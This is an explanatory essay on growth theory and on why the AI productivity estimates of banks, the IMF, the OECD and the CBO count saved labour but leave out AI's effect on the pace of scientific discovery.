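# Why institutional forecasts of AI and growth leave out automated research

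## How economists model ideas and growth

Economic growth is the increase in an economy's output over time. A forecaster estimating how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to growth can count only the hours that AI saves a chemist, or can also count the discoveries the chemist makes in that time. Most forecasts from banks, central banks and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) include only the hours saved.

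AI can raise output by doing existing work more cheaply (the production channel) or by speeding up the discovery of new ideas and technologies (the research channel). Institutions mostly rely on task-based estimates, which multiply the share of work AI can do by its adoption rate and the cost saved on each task. These estimates have no obvious place for discoveries such as a new drug or a better battery. Such discoveries are central to growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why countries get richer over decades.

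### Productivity, levels and growth rates

Economists usually measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital (machines, buildings, software and other equipment). Suppose a country's workforce and capital both grow by 1% in a year, while its output grows by 2%. With 1% more of both, the economy should produce about 1% more, so the extra labour and capital account for half of the rise and TFP growth accounts for the other half. Because statisticians calculate TFP by subtraction and don't observe it directly, it also includes anything else that makes an economy more productive, such as better management.

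Historically, machines and workers have been poor substitutes for each other, as Trammell and Korinek explain in *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020), a survey of the relevant models. When that is the case, each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before, and output per person eventually stops rising unless technology improves.

A gain in TFP can take two forms that look alike in the short run. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, AI might make existing work 5% more productive. If firms take ten years to adopt it fully, growth rises to about 2.5% for that decade and then returns to 2%. Output stays 5% above its old path permanently, which economists call a level effect. If AI instead raises the growth rate to 2.5% permanently, they call it a growth effect.

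| Output after | Without AI | Level effect | Growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 122 | 128 | 128 |
| 50 years | 269 | 283 | 344 |
| 100 years | 724 | 761 | 1,181 |

After ten years the two AI economies are the same size, and a forecaster could not use ten years of growth figures to tell them apart. After a hundred years one is more than 50% larger than the other. Task-based estimates treat the production channel as having a level effect, meaning that the gain stops growing once firms have taken up the saving.

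### Why ideas differ from other goods

The modern account of where technology comes from dates to Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), work for which he shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics. Many earlier models took technological progress as given. Romer treated technology as something people produce on purpose, often for profit, and asked what kind of good it is.

His answer was that an idea is nonrival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Most goods are rival, and so are skills, because a person who can add can be in only one place at a time, and teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first. A design, by contrast, is expensive to create but costs almost nothing to copy.

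Romer gives the example of a firm that makes computer disk drives. Its engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. The firm can double its output by building a second factory and hiring another 100 workers, without designing the drive again. If it had also doubled the design work to 20,000 hours and come up with a 30-megabyte drive, its two factories would produce three times the original amount of storage. Doubling all the inputs, including the design work, more than doubles the output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

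Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the amount of capital per person. Jones (2021) gives an example in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, where a million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the code for a spreadsheet program only once. Similarly, when AI saves a chemist an hour, the time is saved in one laboratory, while every plant in the industry can use a better catalyst.

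The inventor rarely collects all of that benefit. Romer pointed out that a patent on a widget stops other firms from making it, but does not stop other inventors from studying the patent and learning from it. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating firms keep only about 2% of the value they create. Estimates of saved hours roughly measure a chemist's wage, which may therefore be a very poor guide to what the chemist's work is worth to everyone else.

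### The idea production function

Growth theorists model discovery with an idea production function, an equation that relates the growth of technology to the amount of research and the existing stock of ideas. In Romer's version, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the amount of skilled labour in research, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate.

This result depended on the convenient assumption that researchers' productivity rises in exact proportion to the number of existing designs. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose this assumption because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

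Five years later Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted the prediction. They had devoted more and more people to research, and their growth rates had not risen to match. Jones kept most of Romer's model but allowed research to become harder as technology advances. A common way to write the resulting equation is:

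growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which economists measure as TFP. R is research input, the effective amount of research that people and machines do together. The constant θ (theta) sets how much growth a unit of research yields to begin with.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling research raises the growth rate by only about 41%, because some new researchers repeat what others are doing.

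The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns to research, or how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances. With β at zero the last term drops out and Romer's result returns. With β at 1, a technology level twice as high halves the growth that a given amount of research can deliver, and with β at 3 it cuts that growth to an eighth. The value 1 is also a dividing line of another kind. Below it, accumulated knowledge still helps researchers to make larger absolute improvements, though not large enough ones to keep up the percentage rate. Above it, even improvements of a fixed absolute size become harder to find. (Many papers write φ for 1 − β, and some use φ for β itself, so numbers from different papers need translating before anyone compares them.)

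Steady growth follows in a few steps. If A is to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the equation must stay constant too. Each year R^λ rises by λ times the growth rate of R, while A^(−β) falls by β times the growth rate of A. The two changes cancel only if they are equal in size, which gives:

steady growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of R) ÷ β

With λ at 1 and β at 3, research input that grows by 3% a year sustains TFP growth of 1% a year. If research input stops growing, technology still advances, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

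In the formula, steady growth depends on how fast research input grows, not on θ or the amount of research. Suppose AI doubled the world's effective research overnight, and research input then grew at its old pace. With the same values of λ and β, and with TFP growing by 1% a year beforehand, TFP growth would jump to 2%, fall to about 1.6% after ten years and drift back towards 1%. TFP would be about 8% above its old path after a decade and about 26% above it in the end. A one-off boost to research therefore also produces a level effect, though a large and slow one. A lasting rise in TFP growth requires permanently faster growth in research input. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, a review of idea-based models, drew the same distinction for population. A larger population raises either the long-run growth rate or only the long-run level of income, depending on the model.

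Economists call this kind of model semi-endogenous. It is "endogenous" in that research drives growth within the model. But steady growth needs ever more research input, and in the long run the supply of human researchers depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. A country can raise the share of its people who do research, but not beyond 100%. Education has a similar limit. In his 2021 paper, Jones gives the example of researchers who always receive 20 years of schooling. They are more productive than untrained workers, but their advantage stays the same from one generation to the next.

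These limits have not yet determined actual growth. By Jones's accounting, population growth explains only around 20% of US growth since 1950. The rest came from rising educational attainment, better matching of people to jobs, and a rising share of the world's people working in research. None of these can continue indefinitely, so Jones thinks growth could slow markedly. He also names forces that could prevent this. One is the large pool of talented people, in China and India and among women everywhere, who have had little chance to become inventors. Another is AI, because if machines can replace people as researchers, research input can grow without population growth.

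Ideas cross borders, so the equation can mislead when applied to a single country. Luxembourg's growth, for example, also depends on inventions made elsewhere. For most countries, the relevant R is the world's research, so a forecaster who looked only at AI in domestic laboratories could miss most of AI's effect on growth through research.

### How quickly research gets harder

The best-known attempt to measure β is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, so they calculated research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number from research spending, adjusted for the wages of highly skilled workers so that higher pay would not be counted as an increase in research effort.

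Computer chips are their most famous case. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or steady growth of about 35% a year. Companies such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC sustained this growth by doing more and more research. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The growth rate of chip density stayed flat over that period, but it would have risen 18-fold if research productivity had held constant.

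The economy as a whole shows the same pattern. Since the 1930s the effective number of researchers has multiplied, while US TFP growth has been stable or declined. Jones puts the economy-wide β at about 3 if λ is 1. Trammell and Korinek report the estimate of Bloom and colleagues as a φ of −2.1, which makes β 3.1. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the ratio of λ to β as about 0.32, which is equivalent to a β of 3.1 when λ is 1. Growth figures can only be used to estimate this ratio, so if λ were 0.5, β would be about 1.5 and the formula for steady growth would give the same answer.

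Jones calculates a β of only about 0.2 for Moore's law, even though the research requirement rose 18-fold. The value is low because β measures difficulty per unit of progress, and chip density doubled every two years for four decades, an increase of about a million times. With λ at 1, each doubling of density raised the research needed to keep up the pace by about 15%, while a doubling of economy-wide TFP would multiply the research needed by eight. Using the β for computing to forecast the whole economy, or the reverse, will therefore greatly change the predicted effect of automated research.

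Some economists argue that the economy-wide figures could instead reflect researchers spreading out over more kinds of product as the economy grows. Total research could then rise without raising growth, even if no single line of research had become harder. Case studies help to test this explanation. Chip density is a single line of research, so growth in the number of other products cannot easily explain why it takes 18 times the effort. However, the blog Nintil objects that the Moore's law result depends on which firms' research is counted, though it also mentions a follow-up that found declining research productivity outside the United States. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* compares the paper with other researchers' evidence and reaches the qualified conclusion in its title. It seems fair to treat a positive β as well supported and the figure of 3 as rough.

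Research still matters for growth when β is positive, but a given percentage rise in research input produces a smaller percentage rise in technology, and research input must keep rising for growth to continue. Whether research input can rise faster than it has so far depends on where that input comes from.

### Two loops that can speed up growth

In the idea loop, better technology leads to more research input, which improves technology further. A version of this loop may have operated for most of human history. Better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas, some of which improved farming. Erdil and Besiroglu note that this account fits the gradual acceleration of growth in the historical record, although researchers dispute how reliable the older data are. The loop weakened once richer families began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer led to a larger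 population.

AI could restore the feedback from output to research, because output can buy computers and computers can do research. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) worked out a mild form of this idea in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*. The number of scientists does not respond much to economic growth, but the amount of equipment does, because it comes from investment. If research relies more on equipment, then faster growth pays for more equipment, which makes scientists more productive and speeds up growth again. Research has plenty of room to shift this way, since US academic institutions spend only about 4% of their direct research budgets on equipment and software.

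Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from computer-vision research that wide adoption of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, could nearly double US productivity growth. In their model, growth then settles at the higher rate instead of continuing to rise, because human scientists remain part of the process and research keeps getting harder.

The reinvestment loop needs no new discoveries. Output is invested in machines that do workers' jobs, these machines raise output, and part of the increase buys more machines. In today's economy this process soon slows, because a second factory is of little use without a second set of workers. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, investment expands the factory and its workforce together. Trammell and Korinek show that capital can then sustain growth by itself, even with a fixed population and fixed technology. If technology also improves,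 growth can speed up further.

Either loop can speed up growth, and the two can reinforce each other, because higher output pays for more research and better technology makes each machine more productive. How much the loops speed up growth depends partly on weak links, which are tasks that cannot be replaced by doing more of other tasks.

Writers often blur two possible outcomes, accelerating growth and explosive growth. Growth is accelerating if its percentage rate keeps rising, for example from 2% a year to 2.1% and then to 2.2%. Growth is explosive if world output rises by 30% a year or more. At that rate output doubles in less than three years, compared with about 35 years at 2%. Erdil and Besiroglu require output to exceed its highest previous level by 30%, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. Growth can be explosive without accelerating, as it would be at a constant 35%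 a year. If growth instead started at 2% and rose by a tenth of a percentage point each year, it would be accelerating but would take almost three centuries to become explosive.

Trammell and Korinek use "growth explosion" in another sense, to mean growth whose rate rises without limit, whatever its level today. In the more extreme cases they describe, output would become infinite by a definite date. For example, if technology doubles in one year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would occur within two years. They acknowledge that this is physically impossible. They treat such models as descriptions of what growth might look like for a time, until land, energy or some other input that has rarely been scarce limits it.

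## How institutions calculate AI's effect on growth

Economists make most institutional estimates of AI's effect on growth by calculating how much cheaper AI could make the work people already do. These estimates include neither loop.

Institutions start with exposure, the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do or speed up. They then estimate the share of exposed tasks for which using AI is profitable, since the software and the checking sometimes cost more than the worker's time. Next, they estimate the cost saving on each task, usually from experiments that compare workers with and without an AI tool. Finally, they add up the savings across the economy. Suppose AI can help with 40% of tasks, firms find it profitable for half of those, and it makes each one 20% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output for 4% less, which is roughly a 4% rise in total factor productivity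 (TFP).

### From one task to the whole economy

The adding up relies on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. By this theorem, a cost saving on one task raises economy-wide TFP by the size of the saving multiplied by the task's share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. If bookkeeping accounts for 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%. For a technology that affects many tasks, the formula is:

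TFP gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

The formula is simple because it leaves out the knock-on effects of cheaper bookkeeping. Firms would buy more of it, some bookkeepers would change jobs, and prices would shift throughout the economy. A forecaster can ignore these effects if the change is small and markets work well. When markets work well, workers and machines are already in the jobs where they are worth most, so moving a few of them makes almost no difference to total output.

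The theorem also requires competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. Ideas fit neither condition well, because they bring increasing returns and their inventors usually collect only a small part of the value. A forecaster who uses the theorem weights each task by what buyers pay for it, so an hour of a chemist's time counts for no more than any other hour at the same wage.

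### A ceiling of 0.66%

The IMF and others have borrowed Acemoglu's version of this calculation from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He models the economy as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. He counts the productivity gains from AI taking over some tasks and from AI making workers better at the ones they keep. He leaves out scientific discovery because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years.

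Acemoglu based his estimate of exposure on data from Eloundou and colleagues, who had used the language model GPT-4 to assess 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a US database of what workers do in each occupation. He counted a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it. After weighting occupations by their total wages, he estimated that 20% of US work was exposed.

AI would not pay for itself in all of that work. Svanberg and colleagues compared the costs and benefits of computer vision, software that interprets images, and found that it would be profitable in 23% of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied this figure to every kind of AI because he had no other source, and he acknowledged that doing so could affect his estimate. Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6% of the economy's tasks.

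The estimated savings come from two experiments. Noy and Zhang found that people finished short writing tasks 40% faster with ChatGPT, while Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer-service agents resolved queries 14% faster with an AI assistant. The average is 27%. Labour makes up only 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned, so a 27% saving on labour reduces total costs by 14.4%.

The last step is to multiply 4.6% by 14.4%, which gives 0.66%. By this estimate, US TFP will be 0.66% higher after ten years than it would have been without AI, and its annual growth will be less than 0.07 percentage points faster. Later papers often give the total as 0.7%, following the 0.71% in an April 2024 draft, which was quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

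Output rises by more than TFP because higher productivity encourages firms to invest. Acemoglu puts the gain in GDP at 0.93% to 1.16% over the decade, or up to 1.56% if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier kinds of automation. He notes that reinvestment could make output infinite if machines were productive enough at making more machines, but he assumes that they are not.

Acemoglu considers 0.66% an upper limit. Few US firms had invested in AI when he wrote, and reorganising a business around a new technology is slow and expensive. He also thinks the experiments covered unusually easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a method that is simple to learn. Many other tasks depend on context and have no such measure. He assumes that at most 73% of exposed tasks are easy and that AI saves about a quarter as much on the hard ones, which lowers the total to 0.53%.

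Moderate changes to the inputs do not raise the ten-year gain much. In a third experiment, by Peng and colleagues, programmers completed a coding task 56% faster with an AI assistant. Adding this result to the average raises the gain to 0.89%. If AI were profitable in 30% of exposed tasks instead of 23%, the gain would be about 0.9%. With both changes, it would be about 1.2%.

However, the inputs are dated, because the experimenters tested AI tools built on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are far weaker than the systems firms can buy today. A calculation with newer inputs would probably give a larger saving on existing tasks, but it would still leave out any effect of AI on new ideas.

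### The same formula with different inputs

Philippe Aghion, a leading growth theorist, and Simon Bunel, an economist at the French central bank, used the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) but chose new values for its inputs. They arrived at a gain ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of exposed work where AI pays | 23% | 50% |
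| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of total costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Their central estimate is equivalent to 0.68 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. With the lowest inputs they considered reasonable, the gain falls to 0.07 points a year, and with the highest it rises to 1.24.

The largest change is to exposure, which is three times as high. Aghion and Bunel took the 60% from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who compared what AI can do with the abilities each job requires, instead of going through jobs task by task. That figure may be too high for this calculation. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) follows the same approach and classes a whole job as highly exposed if its score is above the median. Sixty per cent of workers could hold such jobs even if AI could help with much less than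 60% of their work.

Aghion and Bunel have a stronger case on profitability. They note that the 23% figure reflects the cost of AI when Svanberg and colleagues studied it, and computing keeps getting cheaper. If costs fall by 22% a year, one estimate of the recent trend, AI would be profitable in about 50% of exposed tasks after ten years. If costs halve every year, it would be profitable in about 80%. Acemoglu argues that firms using AI also need programmers and data, so the total cost will fall more slowly than the cost of chips.

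Aghion and Bunel get a higher saving on labour because they include the programming experiment and use a gain of 25% for customer-service agents, who became faster as they got used to the tool. Their reading of the experiments seems reasonable for a ten-year forecast, though three experiments are a small basis for a figure applied to most of the economy.

Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate by analogy with earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points if AI had the effect that electricity had in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points if it had the effect that digital technology had in the United States from the mid-1990s. They intend both estimates to cover only the production of goods and services, and they acknowledge that AI could also automate the production of ideas. The analogy cannot fully separate the two, because productivity figures from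 those decades include the effects of any inventions that electricity and computers made possible.

### Goldman Sachs and the scientist's saved time

In March 2023, a year before Acemoglu's draft appeared, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They estimated that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, could raise annual US labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years, which would double the recent rate. Labour productivity (output per worker or per hour) also rises when workers get more equipment, so it usually grows faster than TFP.

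The O*NET database sorts work into general activities, such as processing information or scheduling, and Hatzius and colleagues judged 13 of 39 to be exposed to AI. The database also rates difficulty from 1 to 7, and they assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4. In data analysis, working out the interest cost of financing a new building is level 4, and analysing the cost of medical care in all US hospitals is level 6. They excluded jobs that involve a lot of physical or outdoor work.

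On these assumptions AI could automate a quarter of US work. The share is 46% in office and administrative support, 44% in legal work and 29% in computing and mathematics, but only 6% in construction.

Hatzius and colleagues estimated growth from exposure without using Hulten's theorem. They assumed that AI would probably replace workers if it could do at least half of their job, and would help them if it could do between 10% and 49%. Under these assumptions, AI would replace 7% of workers, help 63% and leave 30% unaffected. They then added up three effects on labour productivity: the labour that firms save by replacing people, the higher productivity of the workers who stay, and the output of replaced workers once they find new and slightly less productive jobs. They based the second effect on studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI. These studies typically found that productivity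 growth rose by 2 to 3 percentage points a year.

The result depends heavily on how difficult a task AI can handle. With a limit at level 2, the gain falls from 1.5 points a year to 0.3, and with a limit at level 6 it rises to almost 3. Hatzius and colleagues give 0.3 to 3.0 as the plausible range, and all of it comes from the same three effects on labour, however capable the AI is assumed to be.

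Hatzius and colleagues estimated that AI could automate 36% of work in the life, physical and social sciences, compared with 25% in the economy as a whole. They weighted each occupation by its share of employment, so if scientists held 1% of jobs, for example, they would contribute about a third of a percentage point to the 25%. The time scientists save enters the estimate as saved labour, as it does for an insurance clerk, and the estimate does not include any resulting discoveries that could raise other people's productivity.

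The 13 exposed activities include analysing data and getting information, which covers reviewing earlier research, but not inventing or designing something new. For the activity "identifying objects, actions, and events", an example of a level 6 task is to "determine the reaction of a virus to a new drug". The main estimate assumes AI cannot do tasks above level 4, so it excludes this one.

In the scenario with more powerful AI, the limit rises to level 6 and AI can do this task. But the estimated gain is still only the time virologists save. If their test led to a successful treatment, patients would recover and return to work sooner, and other laboratories could build on the result. Hatzius and colleagues would have needed a different kind of model to count these benefits, because raising AI's abilities in this one only increases the labour saved.

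### Two working papers from the IMF

In April 2025, IMF economists published two working papers on AI and productivity. The IMF publishes working papers to encourage debate, and they do not necessarily represent its official views.

Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, applied Acemoglu's model to 31 European countries. They calculated each country's TFP gain from AI by multiplying exposure, adoption and the cost saving per task. In their preferred scenario, AI raises European TFP by about 1.1% over five years.

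Expected adoption is lower in Europe than in the United States because European wages are lower, so a firm saves less money when AI does an hour of work. The share of exposed tasks where using AI is profitable falls from 23% to 18%, but a more generous measure of exposure more than offsets this. The estimated gain is about 2% in Luxembourg, where wages are high and finance is a large industry, and less than a quarter of that in Romania.

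Misch and colleagues ran 44 scenarios with different measures of exposure and adoption. Norway's gain ranged from almost nothing to 5.1%, so the estimate depends even more on the choice of inputs than on the country. To illustrate the effect of regulation, they assumed that licensing rules, privacy laws and the European Union's AI Act would halve exposure in the work those rules cover. This made the European gain more than 30% smaller.

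This model does not include the production of ideas, and the paper acknowledges that the model is unsuitable for estimating the effects of faster scientific discovery. The model treats a pharmaceutical researcher in Switzerland the same way as a bank clerk, as a set of tasks with a wage.

The second paper, by Cerutti and colleagues, covers the whole world and uses a much larger model. It is a general equilibrium model, in which prices, wages, investment and trade all adjust to one another. The IMF built it to study monetary and fiscal policy. The model divides each region's economy into three sectors, one of which consists of industries especially exposed to AI, such as finance, computing and pharmaceuticals.

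The authors choose the TFP gain before they run the model. They assume that AI raises US TFP by either 1.5% or 4.3% over ten years, figures they derived from earlier simulations for the United Kingdom. For every other region they scale the US figure by three things:

- exposure, the share of workers in highly exposed jobs;
- preparedness, an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation;
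- access to AI chips, data and other technology.

A region with half the access of the United States, for instance, would get half the gain that its exposure and preparedness would otherwise give it.

The model then calculates how the rest of the economy responds. World TFP rises by 0.8% in the low case and 2.4% in the high case, while world GDP rises by 1.3% and nearly 4%. GDP rises more than TFP mostly because more productive firms invest in more equipment. In the high case, US output grows by over 5% and output in low-income countries by 2.7%. Cerutti and colleagues also estimate effects on inflation, exchange rates and trade balances, which a single multiplication could not provide.

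Despite this detail, research never produces any technology in the model. The preparedness index does include spending on research and development, so a country that does more research gets a larger share of the assumed TFP gain. But if AI made every pharmaceutical laboratory in the world twice as productive, the modelers would have to work out the effect on TFP separately and enter it by hand.

### The OECD's sector-by-sector method

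The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published estimates that fall between those of Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs. Its working paper *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) put AI's contribution to US growth over ten years at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 points for labour productivity. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the same economists studied 65 US industries and raised their upper estimate for TFP growth to 0.9 points a year.

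A 2025 paper on the G7 countries, which Filippucci, Gal and colleagues summarise in a policy brief, sets out the method most clearly. The paper starts with an average gain of 30% per task, based on the three most precise experimental results. It then estimates the share of tasks that AI can speed up in each sector. This share is between 50% and 80% in finance, software and other knowledge-intensive services, depending on how capable AI is assumed to be, and between 10% and 30% in farming, mining and construction.

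Filippucci and colleagues count a firm as having adopted AI only if it uses AI regularly in its core business, so occasionally writing an email with a chatbot does not qualify. New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as the remaining firms catch up. The researchers model a slow adoption path on electricity, a medium one on computers and the internet, and a fast one on mobile phones. Depending on the path, adoption reaches between 30% and about 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany by 2034.

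Suppose AI can speed up half the tasks in a sector, 40% of the sector's firms use it, and the gain per task is 30%. The sector's productivity then rises by 6% over ten years, or about 0.6 percentage points a year. Across the G7, the resulting gains in labour productivity range from 0.2 percentage points a year in the least favourable case to 1.3 in the most favourable. Japan and Italy are at the lower end because knowledge-intensive services make up less of their economies.

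These figures exceed Acemoglu's partly because the experiments are interpreted differently. Acemoglu assumes that a faster worker saves only labour, so he multiplies the gain by labour's share of costs. Filippucci and colleagues reason that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a desk and a computer, so they count the full gain towards TFP. With Acemoglu's labour share of 53.5%, this difference alone would almost double the result.

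The OECD economists also go beyond Hulten's theorem when they add up the sectors. They include the purchases sectors make from one another, so cheaper software also lowers costs in banking. They also allow for the Baumol effect. As AI makes some services cheaper, a growing share of spending can end up in sectors where productivity barely improves, which slows average growth. In their latest paper, Filippucci and colleagues find this effect is small if buyers switch readily between products, or if workers and capital can move freely between sectors.

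The G7 estimates group science with law, accounting and consulting under professional services. This is one of the sectors where AI saves the most time, so scientists contribute to the total. Like the other estimates, these include the work scientists get done but not the effects of what they discover.

### A single gain spread over a chosen period

All of these are research estimates, not official forecasts. The OECD policy brief has the same kind of disclaimer as the IMF papers, and Hatzius and colleagues considered their result too uncertain to include in Goldman Sachs's main forecasts at the time. Official forecasters have only recently begun to include AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget projections for the US Congress, first added an AI productivity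 gain to its main projection in February 2026. CSIS warns that federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over the next decade if the gain turns out to be temporary.

The research estimates are easier to compare when the total gain and the period appear side by side. The annual figures below are averages.

| Estimate | Measure | Total gain | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
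| Acemoglu | US TFP | 0.66% | 10 years | 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel, central estimate | TFP | 6.8% | 10 years | 0.68 points |
| Hatzius and colleagues | US labour productivity | about 15% | 10 years | 1.5 points |
| Misch and colleagues | European TFP | 1.1% | 5 years | 0.2 points |
| Cerutti and colleagues | World TFP | 0.8% to 2.4% | 10 years | 0.08 to 0.24 points |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | US TFP | up to about 9% | 10 years | up to 0.9 points |

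In each case the gain is a level effect, and the annual figure depends on how many years the forecaster spreads it over. This is especially clear in Acemoglu's model, which has no growth in it. He compares an economy with AI to the same economy without it and divides the difference by ten years. When Misch and colleagues put his inputs into their European model, they got a total gain of about 0.8%, close to his figure for the United States. But their annual gain is more than twice as large because they spread the total over five years. They chose the shorter period partly because they thought AI's abilities and adoption were unlikely to stay fixed for ten.

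The slower scenarios from Goldman Sachs show the same pattern. The total gain is about 15% whether adoption takes ten, 20 or 30 years, so the annual gain falls from 1.5 percentage points over ten years to about 0.7 over 20 and 0.5 over 30. In the high case of Cerutti and colleagues, the boost fades within the forecast period. World TFP rises by 1.8% in the first five years but by only another 0.6% in the next five.

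Aghion and Bunel state that the rise in growth is temporary and ends once the whole economy has adopted AI. In their figures, US labour productivity growth rose from 1.4% a year between 1984 and 1995 to 2.2% in the years to 2007, when firms were adopting digital technology, then fell to 1.0% in the decade after that. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as its example of an invention whose effect on growth faded once nearly everyone had one.

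Better AI could extend the gain by raising both exposure and adoption, but neither can exceed 100%. If AI could help with every task in the economy and every firm found it profitable, the savings that Aghion and Bunel assume would raise TFP by about 23%. Spread over ten years, this would add more than two percentage points to annual growth, a larger boost than any in the table. Growth would then return to its old rate unless the saving on each task kept increasing or something outside the formula changed how fast new ideas arrive.

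## What the institutions say about automated research

Misch and colleagues leave research out of their calculation but discuss it elsewhere in the same document, as do Aghion and Bunel. These remarks do not change the headline figures, but they show that the economists had thought about research.

Some forecasters do not mention automated research. Others name it only as a risk to their forecast, discuss it without quantifying it, or include part of it in their model. Anyone testing the claim that forecasters omit it therefore has to check each document.

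Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy’s Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) mentions automated research only as a risk. *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2024), by OECD economists, explains how it could work but leaves it out of its growth estimates. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is harder to classify. Its January 2026 forecast (CBO, 2026) attributes AI's contribution to wider adoption, as does its own summary of the full outlook it published a month later. Yet CBO counts human scientists' innovations when it estimates the effects of immigration and new laws, as Betz (2025) explains in *CBO’s Economic Forecast*.

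| Treatment of research | Document | What the authors do |
|---|---|---|
| AI in research not mentioned | CBO, January 2026 forecast; CBO, summary of the February outlook | Attribute AI's gain to wider adoption |
| Named as a risk or uncertainty | Goldman Sachs, October 2025; CBO's full February outlook | List general AI, or faster development of new products, as something that could change the forecast |
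| Discussed but not counted | Filippucci and colleagues, 2024; Baily and colleagues; Misch and colleagues; Aghion and Bunel | Describe or acknowledge the research channel, but leave it out of their own estimates or make none |
| Partly modelled | CBO's method for immigration and new laws, in Betz | Count human scientists and research spending |

### An upside risk at Goldman Sachs

Potential growth is how fast an economy's maximum sustainable output grows. In October 2025, Goldman Sachs economists forecast that AI would raise US potential growth from an average of about 2.1% a year through 2029 to 2.3% in the early 2030s. They expected annual productivity growth to rise from 1.7% to 1.9%. This 0.2-point increase is smaller than the 1.5 points a year that Hatzius and colleagues estimated at the same bank in 2023, but the earlier figure assumed widespread adoption, and the 1.7% already includes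 some gains from AI.

Manuel Abecasis, the economist who wrote the forecast, names two ways AI could push growth higher. Firms might adopt it faster than he expects, or today's models might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He thinks AGI could greatly speed up productivity growth and eventually make human input redundant in knowledge work. That presumably includes research, but he does not separate the gains of faster discovery from those of cheaper office work.

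On the downside, Abecasis warns that scientific and technological progress could slow, so the forecast already depends on the pace of research. He does not list the case in between, where AI falls well short of AGI but still helps ordinary laboratories find better drugs and batteries sooner.

The bank's figures do include research as an industry. Technology and related sectors, including scientific research, engineering and consulting, contributed 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of the recent acceleration in US productivity growth. Abecasis thinks AI explains at least part of the improvement in the technology sector. But these figures measure each industry's output per worker, not what other industries gain from its discoveries.

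### The OECD's scenario and its footnote

Filippucci and colleagues (2024) describe AI as a possible general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. They think AI may differ from earlier examples, such as computers, because it can act more autonomously and sometimes improve itself, and could speed up research.

The institutions describe two routes from AI to faster growth. Firms that invest in AI give their workers more capital, which raises labour productivity directly. AI can also help researchers produce knowledge that spreads to other firms, which raises total factor productivity (TFP). If AI becomes a standard method of invention, it could keep raising productivity at the leading firms, with others following.

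However, new knowledge helps other firms only if it reaches them. Filippucci and colleagues cite work by Corrado and colleagues suggesting that investment in the data companies collect and use to develop products may have added up to a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth. But companies keep much of this data to themselves, which may have slowed the spread of innovations enough to cancel the gain so far. A secret idea is still nonrival in Romer's sense, but only those who know it can benefit from it. Companies could also keep the discoveries they make with AI secret.

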